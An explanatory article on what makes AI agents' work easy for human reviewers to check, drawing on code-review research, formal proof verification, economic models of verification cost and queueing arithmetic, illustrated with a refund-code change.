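# Reviewability of AI agents' work: what determines it and how to measure it

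## What it means for an agent's work to be reviewable

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. Whoever assigns a task to an agent still has to decide whether to accept the result, and agents often produce work faster than anyone can read it. *Reviewability* is how accurately and easily a given reviewer can tell acceptable work from unacceptable, in time to act on it. The subject draws on software engineering, auditing and AI safety. Researchers want to know which properties of the work make it easier to review, whether they can measure the effect, and how much the extra care reduces output.

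Suppose an online shop currently refunds the full price to every customer, and asks a coding agent to change how refunds are calculated. The shop wants to deduct a restocking fee if the customer has opened the box, and to refund the delivery charge only if the item was faulty. The agent could deliver this as one change of 600 lines across thirty files, with the summary "Update refund logic". Or it could deliver the same 600 lines as six changes. The first adds tests that record how refunds work today, and the second gathers the scattered refund code in one place without altering any result. The next three add the restocking fee, the delivery rule, and a new e-mail telling customers what refund they will get. The last switches on the new calculation, at first for a small share of orders. Each change comes with a few sentences on what it does and why, and the shop can test and undo each one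 separately.

Suppose that in both deliveries the agent reversed one condition, so that customers who return an unopened box are charged the fee. Harold (2024) describes a similar error in *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*, a one-page guide for Google's engineers. (A *pull request* is a set of proposed code changes submitted for review before they are added to a project.) He argues that a reviewer is much more likely to notice a reversed "if" when that condition and its test are the only changes than when the pull request touches forty files and does several things. Harold is drawing on an engineer's experience and not a measurement, but a vocabulary for reviewability has to capture how much easier the same error is to catch in one delivery than in another.

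The *unit of review* is the piece of work on which the reviewer gives one decision. Here it is either the whole refund change or each of its six parts; for other agents it may be a single command or a finished task. *Granularity* is how finely the work divides into pieces that someone can judge separately, and *batch size* is how much work the reviewer faces for one decision. Finely divided work can still reach the reviewer in a large batch. If the agent prepares six separate changes and the shop's developer approves them all with one click, the batch is still 600 lines. The number of files matters as well as the number of lines. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide to sizing code changes, describes 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too large, but 200 lines spread over fifty files as usually too large as well.

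*Legibility* is how well the reviewer can follow what the agent did and why. "Update refund logic" provides very little legibility. An agent may also show its user a *trace*, which is a record of its steps, reasons and results. An organisation may keep an *audit record* that someone can later use to reconstruct and judge what happened. *Verification cost* is the time, skill and money it takes to establish whether work is correct. A test that returns one opened and one unopened box exposes the reversed fee in seconds. Without the test, the developer must set up fake orders or reason through the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that when a large change has weak tests, verifying it can take far more effort than accepting it.

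Two rates measure how well a review went. The *miss rate* is the share of faulty work that the reviewer accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound work that the reviewer rejects or flags. Both are needed, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. A fault that passes review and takes effect is an *escaped error*.

*Throughput* is the amount of work that people review and put into use per unit of time. If the agent writes a refund change in ten minutes and the change then waits four days for a reviewer, it adds nothing to throughput during those four days. Making changes easier to produce does not by itself shorten the wait. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of research and peer review, assumes that technology lowers the cost of producing work but not the cost of a reviewer's attention. Reviewers can fit small changes in between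 other tasks, as Harold points out, but if each review takes hours to come back, the author of six small changes may wait six times. Some work is also hard to split, such as a renaming that has to change dozens of files at once.

### Finding an error and limiting its cost

Granularity, batch size, legibility and verification cost all affect whether the developer finds the reversed fee. *Reversibility* is whether, how fully and for how long someone can undo an action's effects, so it affects how much a late discovery costs. Suppose the shop handles 200 returns a day and the fault misprices each by $5. If the developer finds it the next morning, payments are off by $1,000. After thirty days, they are off by $30,000, spread over 6,000 returns. Running the new calculation on only one order in twenty would limit the damage to $50 a day.

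Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *GoEX*, a system for running agents' actions that lets people review them afterwards. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's outcome than to judge the proposed code beforehand. Letting the agent act first is tolerable only if the action can be undone or, where it can't, if there are limits on what the agent can access, which they call damage confinement. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but still deny the agent access to their bank account.

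The developer can restore the old refund code in a minute, but that does not bring back money already paid out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing undo by its consequences rather than by the command, and asks for more evidence and more independent review beforehand when an action is harder to repair. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue that exact restoration is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The refund code meets all three conditions until the first customer gets a wrong refund, when it no longer meets the third.

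Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a bounded and knowable cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. Reading the old refund rules has no effect, while e-mailing a customer is irreversible even if the shop later deletes its own copy. They treat reversibility as separate from severity and permission, because a compensable action may still do serious harm first, and an agent may have permission to take an irreversible action. Applying the classes takes judgement. When one of the two researchers, with AI help, rated 148 software tools, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels. Undoing an action can also do damage. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy wiped out any later edit in every case.

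Granularity helps both with finding errors and with limiting the harm they cause, so the two are not entirely separate. If the restocking fee is a separate change, the shop can withdraw it and keep the delivery rule.

### Which reviewer, how much time, which question

The developer who wrote the shop's original refund code may see the fault at a glance, while the shop's owner, who cannot read code, may never see it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives some idea of how large such differences can be. In its experiment, high-school graduates saw eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of cases correctly, while those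 who said they could not solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly, no better than chance. The groups were small and people rated their own knowledge, but the gap is large and both groups reviewed the same kind of work.

Time matters as much. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models how reliably a person carries out one check as

c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / r(ξ))

where e is the effort spent on the check, ξ (xi) the person's expertise and tools, and ℓ the load, meaning how much the person has to read and keep in mind. The function f lies between 0 and 1 and does not fall as effort or expertise grows. The scale r does not fall with expertise either, so the same load weighs no more on an expert than on a novice, and usually less. Total effort has a fixed budget, so n equal checks get one nth of it each.

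In this model, splitting a change into separate checks helps only if the reduction in load outweighs the loss of effort per check. If the refund change is a single check with a load of 3r, the exponential factor is about 0.05. For a piece with a sixth of that load, the factor is about 0.61. However, each of the six pieces gets only a sixth of the effort, and its load will be more than a sixth of the original because the reviewer needs some of the same background every time. The formula's shape is an assumption, but the trade-off it describes is plausible.

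Reviewability also depends on whether the reviewer is asking if the work is correct, if it is authorised, or if it is what the shop wanted. Tests can show that the code charges the fee on opened boxes, but not whether anyone allowed the agent to edit the payment settings or whether the manager meant the fee to apply to clothes as well as electronics. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze as an example. If an AI claims that the maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check the claim in seconds. If it claims that one of three exits is the nearest, the same drawing hardly helps, and Fok and Weld expect that the person would need the shortest path to all three. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) cites earlier industrial research showing that the reason for a change often matters most to reviewers. It also cites developers who find agents' output hard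 to review and rely instead on whether the tests pass, which at best shows that the work is correct.

### Quality, acceptance and explanation

Reviewability is different from quality. A 600-line change to refund code can be flawless but so tangled that it is hard to review. A reviewer can easily see that a three-line change is wrong if it plainly pays every customer twice. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to find.

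Acceptance is also a poor measure of reviewability. *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review* (Ram, Sawant and colleagues, 2018), which derived a definition of reviewability from developers' judgements, describes a contribution to the software project Mockito that mixed three unrelated fixes with a garbled history of intermediate steps. Reviewers sent it back several times and asked the contributor to split it up, but the project eventually accepted it. The poor presentation made more work for the reviewers without changing the outcome. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) likewise concludes from research on agents' pull requests that whether a project merges them is not a sufficient measure. An acceptance rate can be high because the work is good or because reviewers have stopped reading it.

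Confusing reviewability with explainability probably does the most harm, because language models can produce explanations easily. An explanation describes why an output might be right, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* puts it, whereas a reviewer needs a practical way to discover that it is wrong. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published comparisons of people making decisions with AI advice and explanations. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. No explanation clearly produced that result in the other 24. Fok and Weld classified the comparisons themselves, already knowing the results, so the link between verification and better decisions is a well-supported hypothesis more than a tested finding.

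Palod and colleagues did run a test, with 25 people in each group and in a setting where participants mostly could not check the answers for themselves. Their results translate directly into miss and false-alarm rates:

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning trace | 54.0% | 25.0% |
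| Answer and an argument for it | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% |

The one-sided argument made people say yes more often, whether or not the answer was right. The reasoning trace cut false alarms sharply but left the miss rate almost unchanged. The arguments for and against gave the lowest miss rate, and fewer false alarms than the bare answer. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, so the improvement in the miss rate is only roughly seven judgements, and I would not base a product on it. But the pattern fits *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), in which nurse schedulers tried a prototype. They welcomed the explanations, and eye tracking showed their attention shifting to these from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging.

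### Where the idea comes from

Programmers have reviewed each other's code formally since at least 1976, when Michael Fagan set out a procedure in which a group inspected a program line by line. Ram and colleagues trace today's lighter reviews of single changes back to that procedure, which they replaced because the meetings were slow to arrange. In auditing, the US regulator's 2004 standard, PCAOB *AS 1215*, has an appendix section headed "Reviewability Standard". The standard requires records that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand, and it defines an experienced auditor as someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) later built a legal framework for automated decisions around the same word in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. Change management, the practice of controlling alterations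 to running systems, added the concern with whether a change can be undone. In *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter on Google's methods, Wright asks of any very large change how you would test it, how many people would have to review it and whether you could roll it back. AI safety researchers study *scalable oversight*, which is how people can supervise AI whose work they could not easily produce or check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were concerned with systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), most proposals in that field depend on breaking a hard task into smaller ones that are easier to evaluate. The agent did this when it delivered the refund change in six parts.

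## Theory: what checking costs and how it limits output

An agent saves its user effort only if checking the result takes less effort than producing it, and sometimes it takes far less. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture dates from 1939 and is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, such a map is always reversible if its Jacobian determinant (a quantity calculated from its rates of change) is a constant other than zero. Alpöge had used the AI model Claude Fable to find a counterexample, a map of three numbers. It fitted in a social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reported.

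Checking the counterexample takes two steps. The first is to confirm that the determinant is a non-zero constant, and it works out as −2. The second is to confirm that different inputs give the same output, so the input can't be recovered from the output. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last number in the output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which for (1, −3/2, 13/2) is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* runs the check in Mathematica. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it independently with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

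Finding the map was much harder. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, estimates that the determinant of such a map could contain about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. The map consists of three polynomials, and general polynomials of the same degree have only 120 coefficients each to adjust, or 360 in total. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find a solution.

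The check takes little work because one example refutes a claim about all maps, and the example contains everything the checker needs. Computer scientists study the same gap between finding an answer and checking it in satisfiability problems, which ask whether some combination of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions. With 100 choices there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but a computer can test any one of them in an instant. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow the search has to be. 杨 (2026) notes in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, that turning this into faster practical algorithms will still take a lot of work.

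OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, from the same month, differs because no single example could establish the result. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. It holds, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. The proof covers every dimension, so a reader who wants to be certain has to follow the whole argument. Checking it still takes little effort because a computer follows the argument instead. OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October, as 杨 reports, and a version in the language Lean was ready the next day.

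In Lean, people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a form that leaves nothing implicit. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules. In the talk *Lean* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, points out that others can export the proofs and check them independently. So the reader has to trust a small program rather than a long argument. Formal proofs can be very long. Scientific American describes a system called Gauss that turned one paper into about 120,000 lines of Lean.

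Proof checkers also make it safer to split work. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Hartnett describes how mathematicians can divide a problem into small chunks, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct. This works because each piece has an exact statement of its assumptions and conclusions. The online shop's refund code has no such guarantee, so the restocking fee and the delivery rule could each pass review and still deduct the same $5 twice when both are switched on.

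Much work has neither a short example to test nor a formal version. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness there is hard to establish without expert review. In medicine, even expert review may not be enough. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) write in *Public Data for Health* that people can verify a breakthrough in fields such as parts of mathematics without collecting new data, but they expect many advances in the life sciences to need new observations. They cite a 90% failure rate for drug candidates in clinical trials, and reviewers cannot tell which candidates will fail by rereading the proposals.

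### What a person still reviews in a machine-checked proof

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that a green checkmark can certify the wrong theorem if the translation is wrong.

This could easily happen if someone formalised the Jacobian conjecture but required the determinant to be non-zero at one point, instead of a non-zero constant everywhere. The map that squares a number would then be a "counterexample". Its rate of change at 1 is 2, but 1 and −1 both have the square 1, so it has no inverse. Lean would accept the proof, and the proof would be correct, but it would not disprove the actual conjecture.

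A program can look for some other problems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined one release and found that its main files contained no placeholders for missing proofs, no added axioms and no use of a shortcut that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel. As noze explains, a person still had to judge whether each formal statement matches the conjecture in the title, and an error there causes no visible failure.

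The person also has to compare the formal statement with the claims in the accompanying paper or announcement. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a Lean proof of a counterexample, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the papers' further claim that infinitely many such spaces exist goes beyond the central theorem verified in Lean. Similarly, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that OpenAI's published result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was narrower than its announcement. Ramos and colleagues set a better example by stating that their check covers three or more dimensions but not two.

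With the proof checker, a person has to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, not the whole argument. That is far less text, but the reader must know the field and be able to read Lean. de Moura argues that formal mathematics is easier to read than to write, and that people need to be able to read it. Developers who rely on tests are in a similar position. The shop's developer may not need to read all 600 lines of the refund change, but somebody has to read the tests and check whether they describe the refunds the shop wants to pay.

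### Correct but not yet understood

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They note that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI system can now produce the solution without anyone going through that process. They also say that hurried announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods or cite the earlier work behind them.

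In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes his difficulty understanding a proof in his own field. In 2016 he had proved a weaker form of a theorem in quantum information, and ten years later OpenAI sent him a proof of the stronger form. He presumed it was correct because there was a Lean version, and thought he might check the calculations in an afternoon. But he could not see why anyone would have tried this approach, or what else it might prove. The write-up explained the routine set-up at length, then introduced the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. Better writing would have helped him, but getting a model to write proofs that are easier to check can make it somewhat less accurate, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax.

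In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, as it sometimes does with a human's.

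Both sides expect people to do a lot of interpreting after the answer arrives, but they disagree about whether that is a problem. The Jacobian counterexample is encouraging because Tao published an explanation a day after the announcement. In his explanation, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and a typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, so three inputs share one output. But he had no fully satisfying reason why one step works. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the map but leave its coefficients as an open problem. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

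How much of this a reviewer needs depends on what happens to the work next. An engineer who only applies a theorem needs to know only that it is true. But the shop's developer will have to repair and extend the refund code for years, and passing tests will not show how it works.

### Checking against a budget

If agents make production cheap, checking becomes the expensive part. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this. They compare the cost to automate a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost to verify the result, which depends on human time and on how long feedback takes. The *measurability gap* is the difference between what agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify. The two costs divide work into four zones:

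| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer who works eight hours a day and needs 20 minutes per check can verify 24 pieces of work a day. If an agent produces 30 pieces a day, the reviewer can verify 80% of them. If it produces 240, the reviewer can still verify only 24, or 10%.

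Catalini and colleagues use verification cost to explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread, since a user can judge any of them in seconds. Work is harder to verify when feedback is slow. The shop can test the refund calculation at once, but it might take twelve weeks to learn whether the restocking fee drives customers away. If an agent makes five such policy changes a week, 60 of them will be in force before the first result comes in, and it will be hard to tell which change had which effect. More reviewers would not help much, because the shop would still have to wait to see how customers react.

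Catalini and colleagues worry about the runaway risk zone. A company that puts unverified work into use keeps the gains while others bear part of the harm, so skipping the check can be rational for the company but bad for everyone else. They also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink, because people become experts partly by doing the routine work that agents take over. They call this the Missing Junior Loop.

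The paper's most doubtful assumption is that human limits will keep constraining verification while automation advances rapidly. In the local smoothing case, AI helped with both the proof and its verification. A model wrote the proof, and a day later there was a version that a computer could check. For questions with an exact formal statement, the gap between automation and verification may be closing. Because the paper itself calls for investment in tools that make verification easier, this counts against its forecast of a widening gap more than against its framework.

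Catalini and colleagues also warn that an AI system used to verify another may share its blind spots and so create false confidence. Lean's kernel is not an AI system and applies fixed rules, so it does not share a language model's blind spots. The warning applies most strongly to the formal statement, which people still have to review, because a model that misread the conjecture when writing the proof could misread it in the same way when writing the statement.

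The paper also treats verification capacity as a strict cap on realised economic value, which is too strong because unverified work can still be right and useful. A shop that publishes 1,000 AI-written product descriptions without reading them has probably still gained if 20 of them contain harmless mistakes. Whether a check is worth doing depends on how much harm a mistake would cause as well as on how much effort the check takes.

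### How human effort grows with the task

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, starts from a complaint familiar to people who work with coding agents: the agent makes them faster, but a task twice as large still takes them about twice the effort. In the model, a task consists of E decisions, and human effort H is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where ν (nu) is the share of decisions that the agent cannot infer from what it already knows, so that a person has to specify them. The other three terms are the costs per decision of verifying the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. In the refund change, the agent can guess how to name a variable. It cannot guess whether the fee should apply to clothes.

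Liang then adds *verifiability*, v, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a machine can check the output. One version of the model, with illustrative values, is

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

If 30% of decisions are novel, a task of 1,000 decisions takes 370 units of human effort with no automatic checking and 80 with complete automatic checking. A task of 2,000 decisions takes 740 and 160 units, respectively. Automatic checking reduces the effort per decision by more than three quarters in this example, but total effort still doubles when the number of decisions doubles. Liang's reason is that knowing whether an output is correct doesn't tell you what the correct output is.

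That reason is hard to reconcile with the formula, in which automatic checks also cut the effort of novel decisions by up to 80%. They can both be partly right, because tests let an agent work out for itself how to reach a goal, but only once somebody has stated the goal.

Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is an assumption and calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping". The paper's simulations give scaling exponents between 0.999 and 1.004, where 1 means exact proportionality, but this result was nearly guaranteed because each simulated decision adds its own human effort. The simulations do illustrate how the coefficient can change. With novelty held at 30%, a more capable agent that corrects many of its own mistakes reduces human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36.

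Several of the assumptions fail in ordinary work. Liang treats decisions as roughly independent, but a single instruction to round every refund to the nearest cent settles dozens of them. The model also assumes that the agent learns nothing during a task. If it did learn, and the share of novel decisions fell in inverse proportion to the number already made, specification effort would grow only logarithmically with the size of the task. Liang thinks this is the most likely way for the framework to fail.

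The assumption that a person must inspect some fixed fraction of the output is reasonable if the aim is to find every fault, but not if it is to judge the general standard. If a reviewer checks 299 randomly chosen items and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the items are faulty, whether there are 10,000 items or a million. People also seem to choose what to check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. Some will have checked answers outside the chat, so this figure doesn't include all checking.

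The model does not always apply to mathematics. "Prove the local smoothing conjecture" is a complete instruction, and a longer proof does not make the theorem's statement any longer to read. Liang accepts that human effort stays constant when the goal is fully specified and a machine can verify the result, but argues that few real goals are like this. Someone who asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year may realize that they object to a legally dubious app only when they see one proposed. So the claim that verifiability leaves the scaling unchanged holds only where people still have preferences to discover or specify as the work proceeds. This is probably the case for most software but very little theorem proving.

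The evidence for the model is thin, mainly because nobody has measured ν separately from the results it is meant to explain. Liang cites a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, and attributes the slowdown to highly novel tasks. That is possible, but the slowdown is the only evidence that the tasks were highly novel.

### How often to stop and check

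Liang also calculates how many steps an agent can take between checks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then E steps all succeed with probability p^E. To keep the chance of a faultless stretch above a target R, a person has to check at least every log R / log p steps, rounded down. With a target of 80%:

| Success rate per step | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Steps between checks |
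|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 223 |

Under the formula, the frequency of checks falls faster as agents improve than the logarithmic rate Liang gives. Each extra nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes the stretches between checks about ten times longer. The paper also assumes that every nine takes the same engineering effort, and if so, each such effort cuts the number of checks tenfold. For any given agent, though, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task.

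The calculation assumes that each check finds every fault, and it leaves out the time and effort a check takes. Real errors also cluster. An agent that misunderstands the delivery rule in step 3 will probably repeat the mistake in steps 4 to 20.

### The cost of splitting work

Every review has a fixed cost, because the reviewer has to open the change, recall how the surrounding code works and record a decision. Call this overhead h, and let t be the time to read one line. A batch of b lines then takes h + bt. A change of n lines needs n/b batches, so the total is

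(n/b) × (h + bt) = n(h/b + t)

The reading time, nt, is the same however the developer splits the change. Only the overhead grows. For the shop's 600 lines, with an overhead of 6 minutes and 0.1 minutes per line (both invented for illustration), the totals are:

| Batches | Lines in each | Reading (minutes) | Overhead (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| 6 | 100 | 60 | 36 | 96 |
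| 12 | 50 | 60 | 72 | 132 |
| 60 | 10 | 60 | 360 | 420 |

Overhead and reading take equal time when b = h/t, which here is 60 lines. Below that size the reviewer spends more time getting started than reading.

Reviewing in twelve batches takes 66 minutes more than reviewing in one, so it is worthwhile only if it saves at least that much time by reducing misses, waiting or rework. If a missed fault would take ten hours to repair, twelve batches would have to lower the chance of missing it by 11 percentage points to make up the 66 minutes from that saving alone. With twelve batches, the first 50 lines can also go into use after 11 minutes of review instead of 66.

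Rework can change the comparison quickly. If the reviewer finds one fault, sends the batch back and rereads all of it after the correction, the single batch takes 132 minutes. With twelve batches, only the faulty one needs a second review, so the total is 143 minutes. A second round of correction raises the total to 198 minutes for the single batch and 154 for the twelve. Small batches therefore suit an agent whose work often needs correcting better than one whose work usually passes first time.

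In real reviews neither h nor t is constant. The overhead is lower if the reviewer takes related changes one after another, and higher if the next one arrives three days later, when they have forgotten the first. A tired reviewer may read the last 200 lines of a large batch more slowly, or skim them, saving time but missing faults. Whoever prepares the batches also has to spend effort splitting the work, and splitting can hide a fault that appears only when two pieces run together. The formula only identifies what small batches have to make up for, so repository data is needed to find out how change size affects real reviews.

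### Waiting for a reviewer

How long a change waits depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) an hour, and one reviewer, who can review an average of μ (mu) an hour, takes them in order. Review times also vary at random, and the time already spent on a review does not help predict how much remains.

On average a new change finds L others in the system. Each of them takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new change, so its mean time in the system is W = (L + 1)/μ. While it is there, another λW changes arrive on average, and in a steady queue that number equals L. Replacing L with λW gives

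W = 1/(μ − λ)

Suppose a reviewer can handle 4 changes an hour. If 3 arrive each hour, a change takes an average of 1 hour from arrival to the end of review, and only 15 minutes of that is review. If arrivals rise by 27%, to 3.8 an hour, the average total time increases fivefold, to 5 hours, with review still taking 15 minutes. At 4 or more arrivals an hour, the delay keeps growing.

A faster agent raises λ but not μ, so its extra output mostly lengthens the queue when the reviewer is near full capacity. Easier checking raises μ. If clearer changes and better tests let the same reviewer handle 5 an hour instead of 4, the 5-hour average falls to 50 minutes.

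Splitting a change also affects the queue, because each extra batch adds reviewing time. Suppose a 600-line change arrives every 120 minutes. Reviewing it takes 66 minutes as a single batch but 132 minutes as twelve, so a reviewer who splits every change falls further and further behind. Small batches suit a team that has spare reviewing capacity or can reduce the overhead per review.

These figures are also only illustrations, and real delays can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the 5-hour average would drop to about 2.6 hours. If an agent submits a dozen changes at once, delays get longer. Teams also have several reviewers, who don't work overnight and who review urgent changes first. The model assumes that reviewers work at the same speed and with the same care however long the queue is. But a person with 19 changes waiting, the average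 number in the system at 3.8 arrivals an hour, may start approving them after a glance. This would shorten the queue and raise measured throughput, but it would also raise the miss rate.

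## Experiments with human reviewers

Experiments can test whether reviewers miss fewer defects when they review work in small batches, which partly determines whether the extra reviewing time is worthwhile. Researchers plant a known number of defects in a piece of work and show it to different people in different forms.

### One pull request or two

di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested splitting directly. They recruited 28 people: 12 professional developers, six PhD students and ten master's students. To get to know the code, everyone first added three features to JPacman, a small arcade game written in Java. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files. These lines gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and also moved some code that all the enemies share into one place. Half the reviewers received everything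 in one pull request. The other half received two pull requests, one for each purpose. Both versions contained the same three planted defects.

| Measure | One pull request (14 people) | Two pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False positives | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |
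| Understanding of the purpose | similar | similar | not significant |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

People did not find more of the defects when the change was split into two pull requests. They missed 60% of them, compared with 52% when there was one pull request, a difference that could easily be chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Judging by the averages and spreads that di Biase and colleagues report, splitting could have led each person to find anywhere from about 0.8 fewer to about 0.4 more of the three defects on average.

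The only significant difference was in false positives, meaning comments that reported a defect where there was none. One reviewer of the combined change complained that a loop never used its variable, although the variable set how many times the loop ran and a comment in the code explained this. In screen recordings, reviewers with separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how a piece of code fitted in, which may explain the difference. But the result rests on six false positives for the combined change against one for the separate pull requests, and di Biase and colleagues did not correct for testing several measures. If splitting had no effect, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

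The paper's conclusion also lists more suggested improvements as a benefit of splitting. Reviewers suggested a total of 19 improvements with the split change and 7 without, but the numbers varied so much from person to person that the difference was not significant. Reviewers with two pull requests did rate the work as better separated and better structured, but this did not measurably improve their understanding or their search for defects.

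This result counts against the strongest version of Harold's claim that a reviewer is much more likely to notice an error in a small, separate change. It is weaker evidence about the shop's 600 lines, because the combined change was only about 100 lines long, a reasonable size by Google's guide, and the researchers split it only once.

### Larger changes

Size made a clear difference when the changes differed more in size. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, nearly all of them professional developers, review three changes to a text editor. Reviewers saw 31 lines with three defects in the small change, and 233 and 490 lines with ten and nine defects in the two large ones. They found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

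Some defects are harder to spot than others, so the researchers also compared how often reviewers found one kind of mistake in small and large changes. A function that moves a table column expects the old position first and the new position second, but the code that calls it passes them in reverse order. Neither piece of code looks wrong alone, so a reviewer has to connect the two. In the small change, 38 of 50 people (76%) found the swapped positions. One of the large changes contained two similar swaps. Of the 25 people who reviewed it as their first large change, nine found one swap and eight found the other.

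The small change always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the gap. But people found the swaps about as often when the change containing them came last of the three reviews as when it came second, which suggests tiredness was not the main cause.

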